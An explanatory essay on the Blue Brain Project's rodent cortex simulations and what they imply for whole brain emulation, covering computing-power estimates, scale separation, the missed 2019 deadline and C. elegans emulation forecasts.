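# The Blue Brain Project as evidence about whole brain emulation and digital minds

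## What Blue Brain built and how it differs from a brain emulation

The Blue Brain Project was a Swiss research programme that built detailed computer models of rodent brain tissue. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded it in 2005 at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), a technical university, and it closed at the end of 2024. Its best-known product is a simulation of a block of rat cortex smaller than a pinhead. The project is often cited outside neuroscience. Some writers on the future of AI take it as a sign that computers will one day run copies of human brains, while others take it as a sign that such copies are a long way off. Philosophers have asked whether a simulation of this kind could be conscious.

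### Emulation and simulation

Such a copy is usually called a whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford, describes the basic method as scanning a particular brain in detail and building from the scan a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

The roadmap takes the term "emulation" from computing. An emulator for an old games console reproduces on a laptop what the console's processor and memory did with each instruction, so the old games run with their original bugs. It doesn't model the voltages inside the chips, which make no difference to the games. A programmer who rewrites one of those games from scratch so that it looks right on the screen has reproduced less of the original. The roadmap defines an emulation as a one-to-one model with all the relevant properties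 of the original, and a simulation as a model with only some of them.

Sandberg and Bostrom also offer a stricter version. Describe a system by its state x, a rule f by which inputs I change that state, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains probably can't be emulated in this strict sense, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and two chaotic systems that start in slightly different states drift apart. The roadmap therefore suggests requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behaviour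 might then differ from the original's, but it would still be something the original could have done.

A mind emulation is a brain emulation good enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a person emulation reproduces one particular mind. The definition of emulation does not specify which properties are relevant, or therefore how detailed the model must be.

### The project from 2005 to 2024

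In June 2005 EPFL and IBM signed an agreement that brought a Blue Gene supercomputer to the Lausanne campus, according to the Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements*. Early the next year Markram published the project's aims, which were to simulate mammalian brains in accurate biological detail and eventually to trace how intelligence arises in them. The first target was a single cortical column from a two-week-old rat, a cylinder about half a millimetre wide with some 10,000 neurons. Markram decided against treating each neuron as a point, which would have needed less computing power. He argued that a function can always be engineered in many ways, so a model that performs it may not do so the way the brain does. This is close to the roadmap's reason for preferring emulation to simulation. But the plan did not include scanning the brain of any particular person or rat.

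Accounts differ slightly on when the first column was finished, depending on what counts as finished. The project's timeline lists a version with simplified neurons in the summer of 2006 and a completed initial model in November 2007. Waldrop reports in *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism*, a 2012 news article for the journal *Nature*, that the team had linked about 10,000 detailed neuron models by 2008 and was simulating 100 interconnected columns by 2012.

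By then Markram, who had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, was seeking European money for a much larger project. The Blue Brain team assembled a consortium and applied in December 2010 for funding for the Human Brain Project, whose key objectives included reconstructing and simulating the whole human brain. The European Commission selected the project in January 2013, and work began that October. Its ten-year funding period has since ended. BioTechniques' *The Human Brain Project* reports 607 million euros in grants and 155 participating institutions.

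Blue Brain continued with Swiss federal funding, and its stated goal became modeling the mouse brain. According to its website, the project closed at the end of 2024, and its successor, an independent not-for-profit foundation, launched in 2025. The foundation gives outside researchers "virtual labs" where they can build and run models.

### How the team built the 2015 model

The project's central scientific result is a 2015 paper in the journal *Cell* by Markram, Muller and colleagues. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* describes a microcircuit, the paper's term for the kind of small block of cortex that earlier accounts call a column.

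The researchers used thin slices of cortex from two-week-old male rats, taken from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons and stained them, but most of the stains were not good enough to use. Experts could sort 2,052 cells by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these into three-dimensional digital form. With help from the older literature, the team identified 55 shape types. For a few rare types it had no tracing, so it substituted a cell of the same kind from a neighbouring layer. Slicing also cuts off branches, so the team used an algorithm to regrow the missing ends. Another algorithm made more digital cells by copying existing ones with slightly altered branch angles and lengths.

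Neurons with the same shape can fire differently, so the team injected standard pulses of current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 electrical types, such as steady firing and stuttering. Combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 types of neuron.

Cortex in this area has no visible columns, so to set the size of the block the cells would fill, the researchers widened a cylinder until the density of dendrites (a neuron's receiving branches) at its centre had almost stopped rising, at a radius of 210 micrometres. They then reshaped the cylinder into a six-sided prism about two millimetres tall, with a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres. Published neuron densities differed by a factor of two, so the team made its own count in six animals and found about 109,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, or about 31,000 in the prism. Software placed the cell bodies at random within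 their layers and chose a shape for each from the 8 percent of the library that best fit its position.

The wiring matters most for the comparison with emulation, because nobody had traced it. The computer first found every place where an axon, the outgoing fibre of one neuron, came close enough to another neuron's dendrite to touch it. There were about 638 million such places, far too many. The algorithm then pruned in three rounds:

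1. It deleted a share of the touches at random.
2. It deleted connections that rested on too few touches, since connected neurons in cortex typically share several synapses.
3. It deleted further connections at random, until the spacing of synapses along the axon and the proportion of connected pairs came out right.

About 37 million synapses survived, roughly one touch in seventeen, and they make up about 8 million connections between pairs of neurons.

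Markram and colleagues estimated that fibres from outside the block would add 147 million synapses, for a total of 184 million. An electron-microscope study of similar tissue gave 182 million. The totals agree closely, but the estimate assumes a fixed number of synapses per micrometre of dendrite, so the comparison tests the amount of dendrite in the model more than the pruning rules. The estimate also implies that only a fifth of the synapses these neurons would have in a living rat come from their neighbours in the block.

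Finally, the team modelled how the cells fire. They used compartment models, which divide a neuron into many short electrical segments and compute the voltage in each. A search program adjusted the densities of up to 13 kinds of ion channel, the pores through which current crosses the membrane, until each model neuron fired like the recorded ones. The team then tested the models on new stimuli and kept the roughly 40 percent that passed. Synapses were harder to model because no one had measured the strength of the vast majority of the 1,941 kinds of connection between shape types, so the researchers generalised from the few known cases. Even the known values gave responses that were too weak. The researchers concluded that earlier experiments had underestimated synaptic strength, and raised the values about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones.

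### What the model reproduced

The paper's best-known claim is that its simulations reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". The team did fit parameters for single cells and single synapses, but it did not later adjust them to make the whole circuit match the experimental results.

The simulation correctly predicted a change in the activity of brain slices at different calcium levels. Experimenters usually keep slices in a fluid with about twice the calcium of a living brain. At that level, the simulated tissue produced slow bursts of activity, about one a second, that swept through all the layers. At the lower level, the bursts vanished and the neurons fired irregularly and out of step. The researchers then tried both levels on real slices and saw the same change.

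They also compared the model with published recordings from live animals:

- **A flick of a whisker.** The team imitated this with a single pulse in 60 fibres from the thalamus, the relay station for touch. Most responding cells fired within 10 to 20 milliseconds, with inhibitory cells generally first, as in anaesthetised rats. Fewer cells than in the rats responded by falling quiet.
- **Spike triplets.** Trios of neurons in layer 5 fired in precisely timed sequences, as other researchers had found in living cortex.
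- **"Soloists" and "choristers".** Some neurons fired in step with the population and others went their own way. The model had somewhat too many of the first sort.
- **Balanced currents.** Strongly correlated excitation reached the neurons, but matching inhibition cancelled it, as theorists had proposed to explain why cortical neurons fire so independently.

Markram and colleagues call the agreement qualitative. They ran all of these comparisons near the calcium level at which the circuit switches from synchronous to irregular firing, and at a lower level the triplets disappeared. Choosing that calcium level therefore partly substituted for tuning the model. The model also failed to reproduce the well-known alternation of living cortex between active "up" states and silent "down" states.

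This is still a respectable record for a model based on slices of immature tissue, but it covers only patterns of firing. The closest thing to a task was a simulation that tested whether single neurons in layer 5 responded differently to inputs at two places. Many did when the places were 150 micrometres apart. The team did not test behaviour, memory or lasting learning, and this model would not have allowed it. Its synapses weaken and recover over fractions of a second, but they have no mechanism for lasting change. The model also leaves out glia (the brain's supporting cells), blood vessels and the chemical signals that alter the state of whole circuits.

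Kevan Martin, a neuroscientist in Zurich, complained to Waldrop in 2012 that the simulated tissue had no input from sense organs, no output to the rest of the brain and almost no interesting behaviour. The 2015 version partly addressed the first complaint with artificial thalamic fibres, but the other two still applied.

The project published its data and models, so other laboratories can at least check the work. Borges, Moreira and colleagues rebuilt the circuit in different software (*Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE*, 2022).

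### The larger model

The largest Blue Brain model with published tests of its activity seems to be one that the team released in 2023 and described in full in *eLife* in January 2026. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) simulated 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses across eight subregions of the rat's touch cortex, about 140 times the size of the 2015 block. The companion paper, *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* (Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues, 2026), gives 14.2 billion synapses because it includes those from fibres from outside the modelled region.

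The team fed noise into the cells to stand in for the rest of the brain. Ten free parameters controlled this input, nine for its strength in different groups of neurons and one for the structure of the noise. The rest of the model stayed as built from measurements of cells and synapses. With one setting of the ten parameters, the model reproduced five laboratory experiments. The team had used two of these for calibration, so three were independent tests. Those three covered the pathway from layer 4 to the layers above, the coding of information by inhibitory cells, and the response to visual contrast, which the team recreated in a model of cortex that handles touch. Later work has used the model to study lasting changes in synapses, which the 2015 paper left out. The model is still a piece of cortex without a body, so it cannot produce behaviour.

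The data did not grow in proportion to the model. The library of traced cell shapes has 1,017 entries, against 1,009 in 2015, so each shape is used for about 4,000 neurons on average. Where measurements were missing, the team used data from mice for rats, from adults for juveniles and from one brain region for another. Reimann and colleagues also compared the model's wiring with an electron-microscope map of real cortex and found mismatches. Rules about where branches meet accounted for the targets of one major class of inhibitory neuron but did not capture the targeting patterns of two other classes. The team released a corrected version alongside the original.

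The Blue Brain Project's *Press Resources* give bigger numbers, listing 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses as "modeled". But in the project's timeline, 88 billion is the number of connections in a 2019 model of the wiring of the mouse neocortex, which had 10 million neurons. That model was a statistical wiring diagram meant as a basis for later simulations.

### A composite of many animals

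None of these models represents a particular rat or mouse. The data for the 2015 reconstruction came from many animals and in some cases from different regions of cortex. The team built five versions with layer heights and cell densities from five individual rats, but the cell shapes, firing patterns and wiring rules in all five came from the pooled data.

The project's own vocabulary can obscure this difference. Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, state the goal as a "digital copy of the brain". They explain that the copy has to come from general principles that fill the gaps, because no complete map of a brain exists or is likely to come from experiments alone. The Blue Brain Project's closing statement, *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*, says more plainly that the models "are not exact digital twins of a specific brain" and capture average information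 about neurons and their connections.

This is a strength for the project's purposes. Markram and colleagues generated seven random versions of each circuit, with different wiring but the same statistics. They placed more trust in results that held across all seven, because those results could not depend on one accidental arrangement of synapses. An emulation, however, has to preserve the arrangement found in one particular brain. If memories lie in the pattern and strength of an individual animal's synapses, a whole brain built by Blue Brain's method would be typical of a rat but would not contain the memories of any actual rat.

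## How much detail and computing power an emulation needs

A model built from a scan of one particular rat would keep that animal's wiring, but its makers would still have to decide how much detail to include in each cell. The model can be fairly small if firing patterns are enough, but it needs far more data and a far larger computer if memory depends on individual proteins inside the synapses. Blue Brain's models have one particular level of detail, and the machine that ran the first of them gives a rough idea of how much computing power that level requires.

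### Blue Brain in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap covers the project only briefly. A short entry in a list of large simulations describes a cortical column of about 10,000 neurons with complex shapes and 10⁸ synapses, simulated on a Blue Gene supercomputer with about 8,000 processors. The entry draws no conclusion about emulation. An appendix compares some twenty simulations, and its row for Blue Brain lists the computer's peak speed as 22.4 TFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations per second). The row gives no figure for how long the computer took to simulate one second of biological time, and the note beside the empty cell reads "Not documented?".

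The synapse count looks like an early expectation, because it implies 10,000 synapses per neuron, while the 2015 reconstruction had about 1,200 per neuron inside the block.

Sandberg and Bostrom observe in the roadmap that the models of the time were "not driven by scanned data", and that modellers drew the differences between individual neurons from a preset random distribution. Blue Brain's later models used traced cells but still derived their wiring from statistical rules.

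This keeps the project short of a milestone that the roadmap calls "partial emulation". That milestone requires emulating a complete small system, such as a retina or a circuit in the visual cortex, using data scanned from a particular brain rather than general data about the species. Size makes no difference, so the 4.2-million-neuron model is no closer to the milestone than the first column was. Even a simulated animal with a body and behaviour would fall short if it were based on what is typical of the species. Blue Brain's catalogue of cell types fits better under an earlier goal, the "parts list", an inventory of components and their interactions. Sandberg and Bostrom consider such a list useful but do not count it as an emulation.

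### Levels of emulation

The roadmap's eleven-level scale of detail is adapted from one by John Fiala, who took part in the 2007 Oxford workshop that led to the roadmap. Level 1 represents the brain as a set of functional modules, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. The table shows six of the levels, with the computing power Sandberg and Bostrom estimated was needed to emulate a human brain in real time and the earliest year in which they thought $1 million might buy it. The earlier date follows the price trend for supercomputers, and the later date follows the price trend for ordinary computers.

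| Level | What the model tracks | FLOPS | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 or 2068 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2044 or 2087 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2052 or 2100 |
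| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 or 2201 |

Blue Brain belongs at level 5. The roadmap doesn't assign the project a level, but it lists compartment models, the kind Blue Brain used, at level 5. The match is close but not exact, because level 5 also includes the state of the brain's modulating chemicals, which the 2015 model left out.

Any of these levels can be enough only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation in their roadmap, meaning that one can predict its larger-scale behaviour without tracking everything at smaller scales. A physicist can predict how the light in a laser builds up and dies away without following each atom, but turbulent fluids lack this property because tiny swirls change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such separation at any usable scale. They also cite an experiment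 in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's sensory decision. That result counts against models that average over groups of neurons, but it doesn't show whether a modeller can ignore the molecules inside each neuron.

In an informal poll, workshop participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala expected level 4 to be the minimum for capturing an individual brain, and thought a full account of what ion channels and proteins contribute would probably require level 6 or finer. The poll is weak evidence about the brain because it records the views of a small group who had come to Oxford to discuss emulation. The roadmap's acknowledgements name 13 participants.

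Better evidence would come from simulating the same tissue at several levels of detail and seeing when the results change. Sandberg and Bostrom propose using a very detailed model as a "gold standard" and simplifying it until its behaviour goes wrong. A model like Blue Brain's could be that standard if it is accurate. Its 2015 circuit provides a small example. Calcium clearly affected the circuit's firing, yet a single number for the calcium concentration was enough to reproduce the change.

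### The level 5 estimate

The calculation behind the level 5 figure is short. The roadmap assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ compartments each, roughly one compartment per synapse, which makes 10¹⁵ compartments. It multiplies these by 10³ operations and by 10⁴ time steps per second:

10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² FLOPS

The time step of a tenth of a millisecond is about how long an ion channel takes to open.

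The product is probably ten times too high. The roadmap's table gives the 10³ operations as the number needed per millisecond, and a second has only 10³ milliseconds, so the total should be 10²¹. The number comes from the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich, who estimated that the standard Hodgkin–Huxley equations for a neuron's voltage take 1,200 operations per millisecond. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) converts this to 1.2 × 10⁶ per second, and multiplying that by 10¹⁵ compartments gives 1.2 × 10²¹. An appendix to the roadmap has 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for the same case, apparently because it doesn't convert milliseconds to seconds.

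Correcting a tenfold error moves the dates forward by only about four to six years, because that is how long computing power per dollar takes to grow tenfold by the roadmap's trends. Raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion moves the roadmap's dates for level 5 from 2033 or 2068 to about 2022 or 2049.

An opposite problem seems to make the supercomputer dates too early. They seem to start from Roadrunner, a Los Alamos machine that reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom put its price at about $100 million, but the column is for a $1 million machine. Starting from a computer a hundred times weaker would add about seven years to each date.

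The 2022 date passed without a computer of the required power. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts El Capitan, a leading American supercomputer, at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, and the typical price of machines of this class at about $600 million. Reaching 10²² FLOPS would take nearly 6,000 El Capitans, and even the corrected 10²¹ would take nearly 600.

Memory is less scarce, since the roadmap's level 5 model needs about 10 petabytes and El Capitan has over half of that in fast memory. Moving the data is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak computing speed has tripled, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6-fold and that of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Processors in a large simulation can therefore sit idle waiting for data, a delay that a count of FLOPS does not include.

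### Scaling up Blue Brain's first computer

The roadmap's row on Blue Brain allows a second estimate, which Sandberg and Bostrom do not make. Dividing 22.4 TFLOPS among 10,000 neurons gives about 2.2 × 10⁹ FLOPS per neuron. Multiplying by 10¹¹ neurons gives about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPS for a human brain, a fiftieth of the roadmap's level 5 figure.

This number is hard to use because the cell for running speed is empty. If the computer needed a hundred seconds to simulate one second of activity, a real-time simulation would need a hundred times the computing power, or 2 × 10²² FLOPS. According to the roadmap, most simulations of the period ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, and some were slower still. One IBM simulation on another Blue Gene machine had 22 million neurons of six compartments each and took 5,942 seconds per simulated second. Scaling it up by neuron count alone gives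 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS for a human brain, and adjusting for the slow running speed raises that to 3 × 10²⁰.

Other errors make the estimate too high. Computers seldom reach their peak speed, so the simulation may have used much less than 22.4 TFLOPS. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells have far simpler shapes than those Blue Brain modelled. The figure of 2 × 10²⁰ is best taken as a sign that simulating a human brain with the project's method would have required a computer millions of times as powerful as the one it had in 2006.

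### Fewer compartments

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate lower requirements. The more detailed of their two scenarios gives every neuron five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and synapses that weaken with use and then recover. They conclude that simulating a human brain at this level would require a very large cluster, but that the biggest AI installations could do it. Their example is the AI company xAI's Colossus computer, which with 100,000 chips could in theory exceed 10²⁰ FLOPS at the low numerical precision they assume. Their requirement is therefore at most about a hundredth of the roadmap's 10²² FLOPS.

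The number of compartments explains most of the gap. Five per neuron is 2,000 times fewer than the roadmap's 10,000. At Izhikevich's estimate of the operations per compartment, 86 billion such neurons need about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS. The synapses then need more computation than the compartments. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so updating each one every tenth of a millisecond means 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ updates per second, with several operations in each. Zanichelli and colleagues note that synapses often require most of the computation. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the total by orders of magnitude, although the reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire a lot.

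Blue Brain's neurons fall between the two assumptions. They have hundreds of compartments each, according to *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung in Scientific American. If each compartment needs the same amount of computation as before, 10¹¹ such neurons would need between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPS, not counting synapses. This is somewhat below the estimate from the 2006 hardware, as expected, because Blue Brain's cells have more kinds of ion channel than the basic equations do.

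Emulation may need more computing power than the lower figures suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues call their five-compartment scenario far from full biophysical realism and say that highly detailed models could need hundreds of compartments per neuron. They also leave out glia, modulating chemicals and all long-term change in synapses, so their emulation could not form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom say that leaving out synaptic change would likely produce "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia".

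Discussions of AI often use a still lower number, 10¹⁵ FLOPS. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) takes it from a 2020 survey by Joe Carlsmith and uses it as a benchmark for counting possible digital minds. It is an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities in a brain-like way. A system could do that without reproducing any particular brain, so the figure does not contradict the roadmap's.

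### How much of a cell matters

In the blog post *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect the lower end of these estimates. Hanson compares two routes to human-level AI. The usual route requires software that can stand in for the whole brain. An em, Hanson's word for an emulation of a human brain, requires only models that can stand in for brain cells. A cell serves the brain by taking in signals, changing its internal state and sending signals out. A model has to get this right, but it can ignore most of the machinery that lets the cell reproduce or defend itself.

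Hanson expects the part that remains to be fairly simple. It looks simple in the regions people have emulated, such as those that first process sight and sound, and most cells in other organs also do simple things for the body. Simpler cells would also allow a less detailed scan and a smaller computer. The post does not mention Blue Brain.

Some of the roadmap's numbers support Hanson. Izhikevich's two-variable model neuron takes 13 operations to simulate a millisecond, about a hundredth of what the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes, and it reproduces slightly more of the firing patterns on Izhikevich's list. But the comparison covers only current injected at the cell body, so it leaves out the dendrites, which can do some computing of their own.

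The argument is weakest on the cell's internal state. Early vision and hearing provide good evidence about fast responses but little about how a cell changes over days. About 200 kinds of molecule help change the strength of synapses, and Sandberg and Bostrom leave open whether a model needs them all or whether many are redundant ways of doing a few basic jobs. Blue Brain's 2015 model could not help settle this because it left out lasting change.

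The technology writer Timothy B. Lee rejects the idea that brain cells have a separable job. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, a response to a podcast interview with Hanson, Lee argues that one computer can emulate another only because people designed the computer being emulated. They specified which details matter, so an emulator can follow the specification exactly and ignore the rest. The brain has no specification, so a modeller has to guess which details matter. Lee expects small errors in the guesses to grow, as they do in weather forecasts, until the simulated brain no longer behaves like the real one.

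The brain could have a convenient level of description even though nobody designed it, but Lee is right that nothing guarantees one. Nobody designed atoms either, yet a laser's light follows simple large-scale laws. Cochlear implants replace part of the ear well enough for many deaf people to follow speech, although no one had a specification for the ear. The ear is an easier case than most of the cortex, because its job is much better understood.

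The weather comparison is also less damaging than it looks, because a forecast fails if it gets next month's rain wrong, while under the roadmap's looser definition of emulation, a copy can diverge from the original's exact future and still count. A commenter on Lee's post similarly remarked that it hardly matters whether an uploaded person chooses cornflakes or porridge three months later. Lee's objection would succeed if small errors changed a person's memories or character. Whether they would is again the question of scale separation, which only experiments can answer.

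### The dispute over IBM's "cat brain"

In 2009 Markram attacked a simulation for having too little detail. IBM had been Blue Brain's partner since 2005, but relations soured after Dharmendra Modha, an IBM researcher, started a competing project. Modha announced a simulated mouse brain in 2007 and a simulated cat brain in 2009. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the cat simulation was a scam and "nowhere near a cat-scale brain simulation", and sent copies of the letter to reporters. According to Scientific American's excerpt, the scientific complaint was that Modha's model neurons were much less faithful to real ones than Blue Brain's.

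Seung agrees that Blue Brain had the more realistic neurons, but argues that Markram's attack cast doubt on Markram's own work as well. Anyone can run a huge number of equations and call the result a brain. Neither more detailed neurons nor more of them would show that it is one, and Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success. Seung accepts that researchers could eventually test whether an emulation passes for the original, but this would help only near the end of the work, so they need another way to measure progress until then.

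Later work supports the point about size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation by Lu and colleagues that had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on a cluster of about 14,000 graphics processors. Its neurons were simple units without branches, and its wiring came from brain scans far too coarse to show single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues class such work as a test of what computers can handle.

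A model's detail is a better guide than its size, but it can also mislead. Different combinations of ion channels can produce the same firing, so a model may match the recordings for the wrong reasons. Seung worried most about Blue Brain's wiring, because biologists had already found exceptions to the rule that synapses form by chance where branches meet. Researchers had the opposite problem with the roundworm *C. elegans*, because they had its complete connectome, or wiring map, but no good models of its neurons. Seung concludes that a brain simulation needs both a connectome and good models of neurons. Models of cell types could be the same for everyone, while the connectome would hold what is unique to a person.

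In Blue Brain's later work, three independent tests of its largest model partly met the criterion Seung wanted, but mismatches between that model and a map of real cortex confirmed the worry about wiring.

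## What a missed deadline says about emulation timelines

Seung complained that Blue Brain had no clear criterion for success, but Markram had at least given it a deadline. In *A brain in a supercomputer*, a talk at TEDGlobal in Oxford in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain "within 10 years". He added that if the team succeeded, it would send the conference a hologram to talk to the audience. No such brain existed in 2019. How much this counts against emulation depends on what the forecast was based on and whether anyone else had thought the date likely.

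### The promise and the result

Markram had made similar forecasts before. *Out of the Blue*, Lehrer's 2008 profile of the project, quotes a prediction that the computer would be talking within ten years. Markram told Lehrer that the column was built and running, and that "now we just have to scale it up".

Markram's talk shows why scaling up seemed to be all that remained. He said that simulating the activity of the neocortex took a handful of equations and a very big computer. Each neuron needed about one laptop's worth of computing, so a column of 10,000 neurons needed 10,000 laptops, which IBM could pack into a machine the size of a refrigerator. By the same rule, a human brain would need 8.6 million of these machines. To fit that much computing into one of them by 2019, computers would have had to double in power every five months. At the rate in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, tenfold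 every four to six years, it would take until about 2037 to 2050. The 2019 date was therefore too early even if the equations were right and the biological data complete.

On the tenth anniversary of the talk, the Atlantic article *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* (Yong, 2019) compared the promise with the result. The project's best-known simulation was still its 2015 model of a block of rat cortex, which has one neuron for every 2.8 million in a human brain. Markram told Yong that political resistance had slowed the work but would not stop it, and gave no new date.

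In 2014 almost 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter calling the Human Brain Project badly conceived, and a year later a mediation committee told it to concentrate on fewer activities. The European project then turned to databases and software, so its record doesn't show what ten years of undivided effort would have achieved. But Blue Brain kept its Swiss funding and its method, and had 140 people in 2019. In 2023 its largest tested model still covered only part of a rat's cortex. Political opposition can explain some of the delay, but not why Blue Brain fell so far short of its goal.

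### How the goals shifted

In *How Blue is the Sky?*, a review of both projects in *eNeuro*, Frégnac (2021) traces how their goals changed. They first aimed to build a full digital brain that would help explain the mind, and later to provide searchable databases and tools that other scientists could use to build models. Markram was already describing the work this way in 2011, when he told *Science* that the team was building "a facility to build brain models" and that the result would be far more boring than the public hoped.

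The bolder version persisted. A summary printed with an article by Markram (2012) in Scientific American said that by 2020 digital brains might represent a single cell "or even the whole brain", a range so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. The film-maker Noah Hutton, who spent a decade documenting Blue Brain, recalls in Scientific American that about three years into filming there were magnificent animations of rat cortex but little progress towards a human brain. Talk of a larger and supposedly necessary Human Brain Project began soon afterwards. By 2021, according to Frégnac, Blue Brain's official end-point was 2050, 31 years later than the date given in 2009.

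Frégnac blames much of the over-promising on the competition for European "flagship" funding, in which each project could ask for up to a billion euros. A ten-year horizon suited everyone involved, because funders could expect a result in their lifetimes and, if none came, the project's leaders could say there had been too little money or cooperation. Frégnac is not neutral, having criticised the Human Brain Project in *Nature* in 2014, but his point about incentives is a good one. A date picked under such pressure is weaker evidence of how hard the task is than a forecast by someone with nothing to gain from it.

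The review also contrasts the brain projects with two earlier successes. The Human Genome Project began with a technology that could plausibly do the job, and the moon programme had a clear test of success in the safe return of the astronauts. Blue Brain had no comparable test. Its team took the mixture of sparse firing and travelling waves in its simulations as encouraging, but Frégnac notes that large models with much less biological detail produce similar activity. Such results can't show whether the added detail contributed to the activity, which counts against the view that detail and computing power would be enough.

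### What other forecasters expected

The roadmap's authors did not expect emulation by 2019. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper from Oxford, estimates the date by running a large number of random scenarios. Each scenario requires a powerful enough computer, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The last of these to arrive sets the date:

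T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

For the hardware, the program draws a level of detail at random, centred on the roadmap's electrical models of neurons, and converts it into a computing requirement. It also draws a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing that eventually flattens out. The hardware is ready when the budget covers the required computer. Serious work on scanning starts sometime in the next 30 years and takes ten years, give or take ten. The neuroscience starts at the same time, but its duration varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

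Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates run from 2053 to 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 is 2.4 percent. Hardware is the last piece to arrive in 56 percent of cases, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. With a different set of historical computing prices, the median moves only to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which computers never become good enough rises from 20 to 51 percent.

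Sandberg says that these results should be taken "with a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine the author's own guesses. The model also assumes that a scan can be turned into a working brain at all, so it gives no probability that emulation is possible. It is still useful for judging the missed deadline, because it shows how little a well-informed believer in emulation had staked on 2019. In terms of odds:

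odds after the miss = odds before × P(no emulation by 2019 | feasible) / P(no emulation by 2019 | infeasible)

If emulation is infeasible, the probability of not having it by 2019 is 1. Someone who thought that emulation, if feasible, had an even chance of arriving by 2019 should therefore halve the odds that it is feasible. Someone who accepted Sandberg's figures should lower those odds by only about a fortieth, even if the whole 2.4 percent had been placed before 2019. The missed deadline is also consistent with Robin Hanson's expectation that ems will arrive within perhaps a century, but a forecast that loose would be consistent with almost any disappointment this early.

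We also learn little from slow progress if neuroscience is the bottleneck. Sandberg points out that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after a long period in which most people thought the field was making no progress. This is a fair reason not to read too much into a lack of results, but it also makes the forecast harder to refute.

### The worm as a test

Writers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, have often judged progress toward emulation by the roundworm *C. elegans*. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2011 Jeff Kaufman asked on the forum why nobody had yet uploaded the worm. He found three abandoned projects and concluded that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away.

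Two people working on new worm projects replied. One, David Dalrymple, was 76 percent confident that there would be a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system by June 2014, and 99.8 percent confident that there would be one by the start of 2020. niconiconi (2021) revisited these forecasts in *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* and found that both had failed. Dalrymple had left his project in 2012. The other project, OpenWorm, was 20 to 30 percent of the way to such a simulation in 2015, by its coordinator's estimate.

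Dalrymple's missed deadline is more troubling for emulation than Markram's because Dalrymple's plan addressed the right problem in about the smallest nervous system available, and the forecast was still badly wrong. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed. He planned to find out what the components did by stimulating neurons in living worms and recording the effects, and didn't expect detailed equations to make up for missing measurements.

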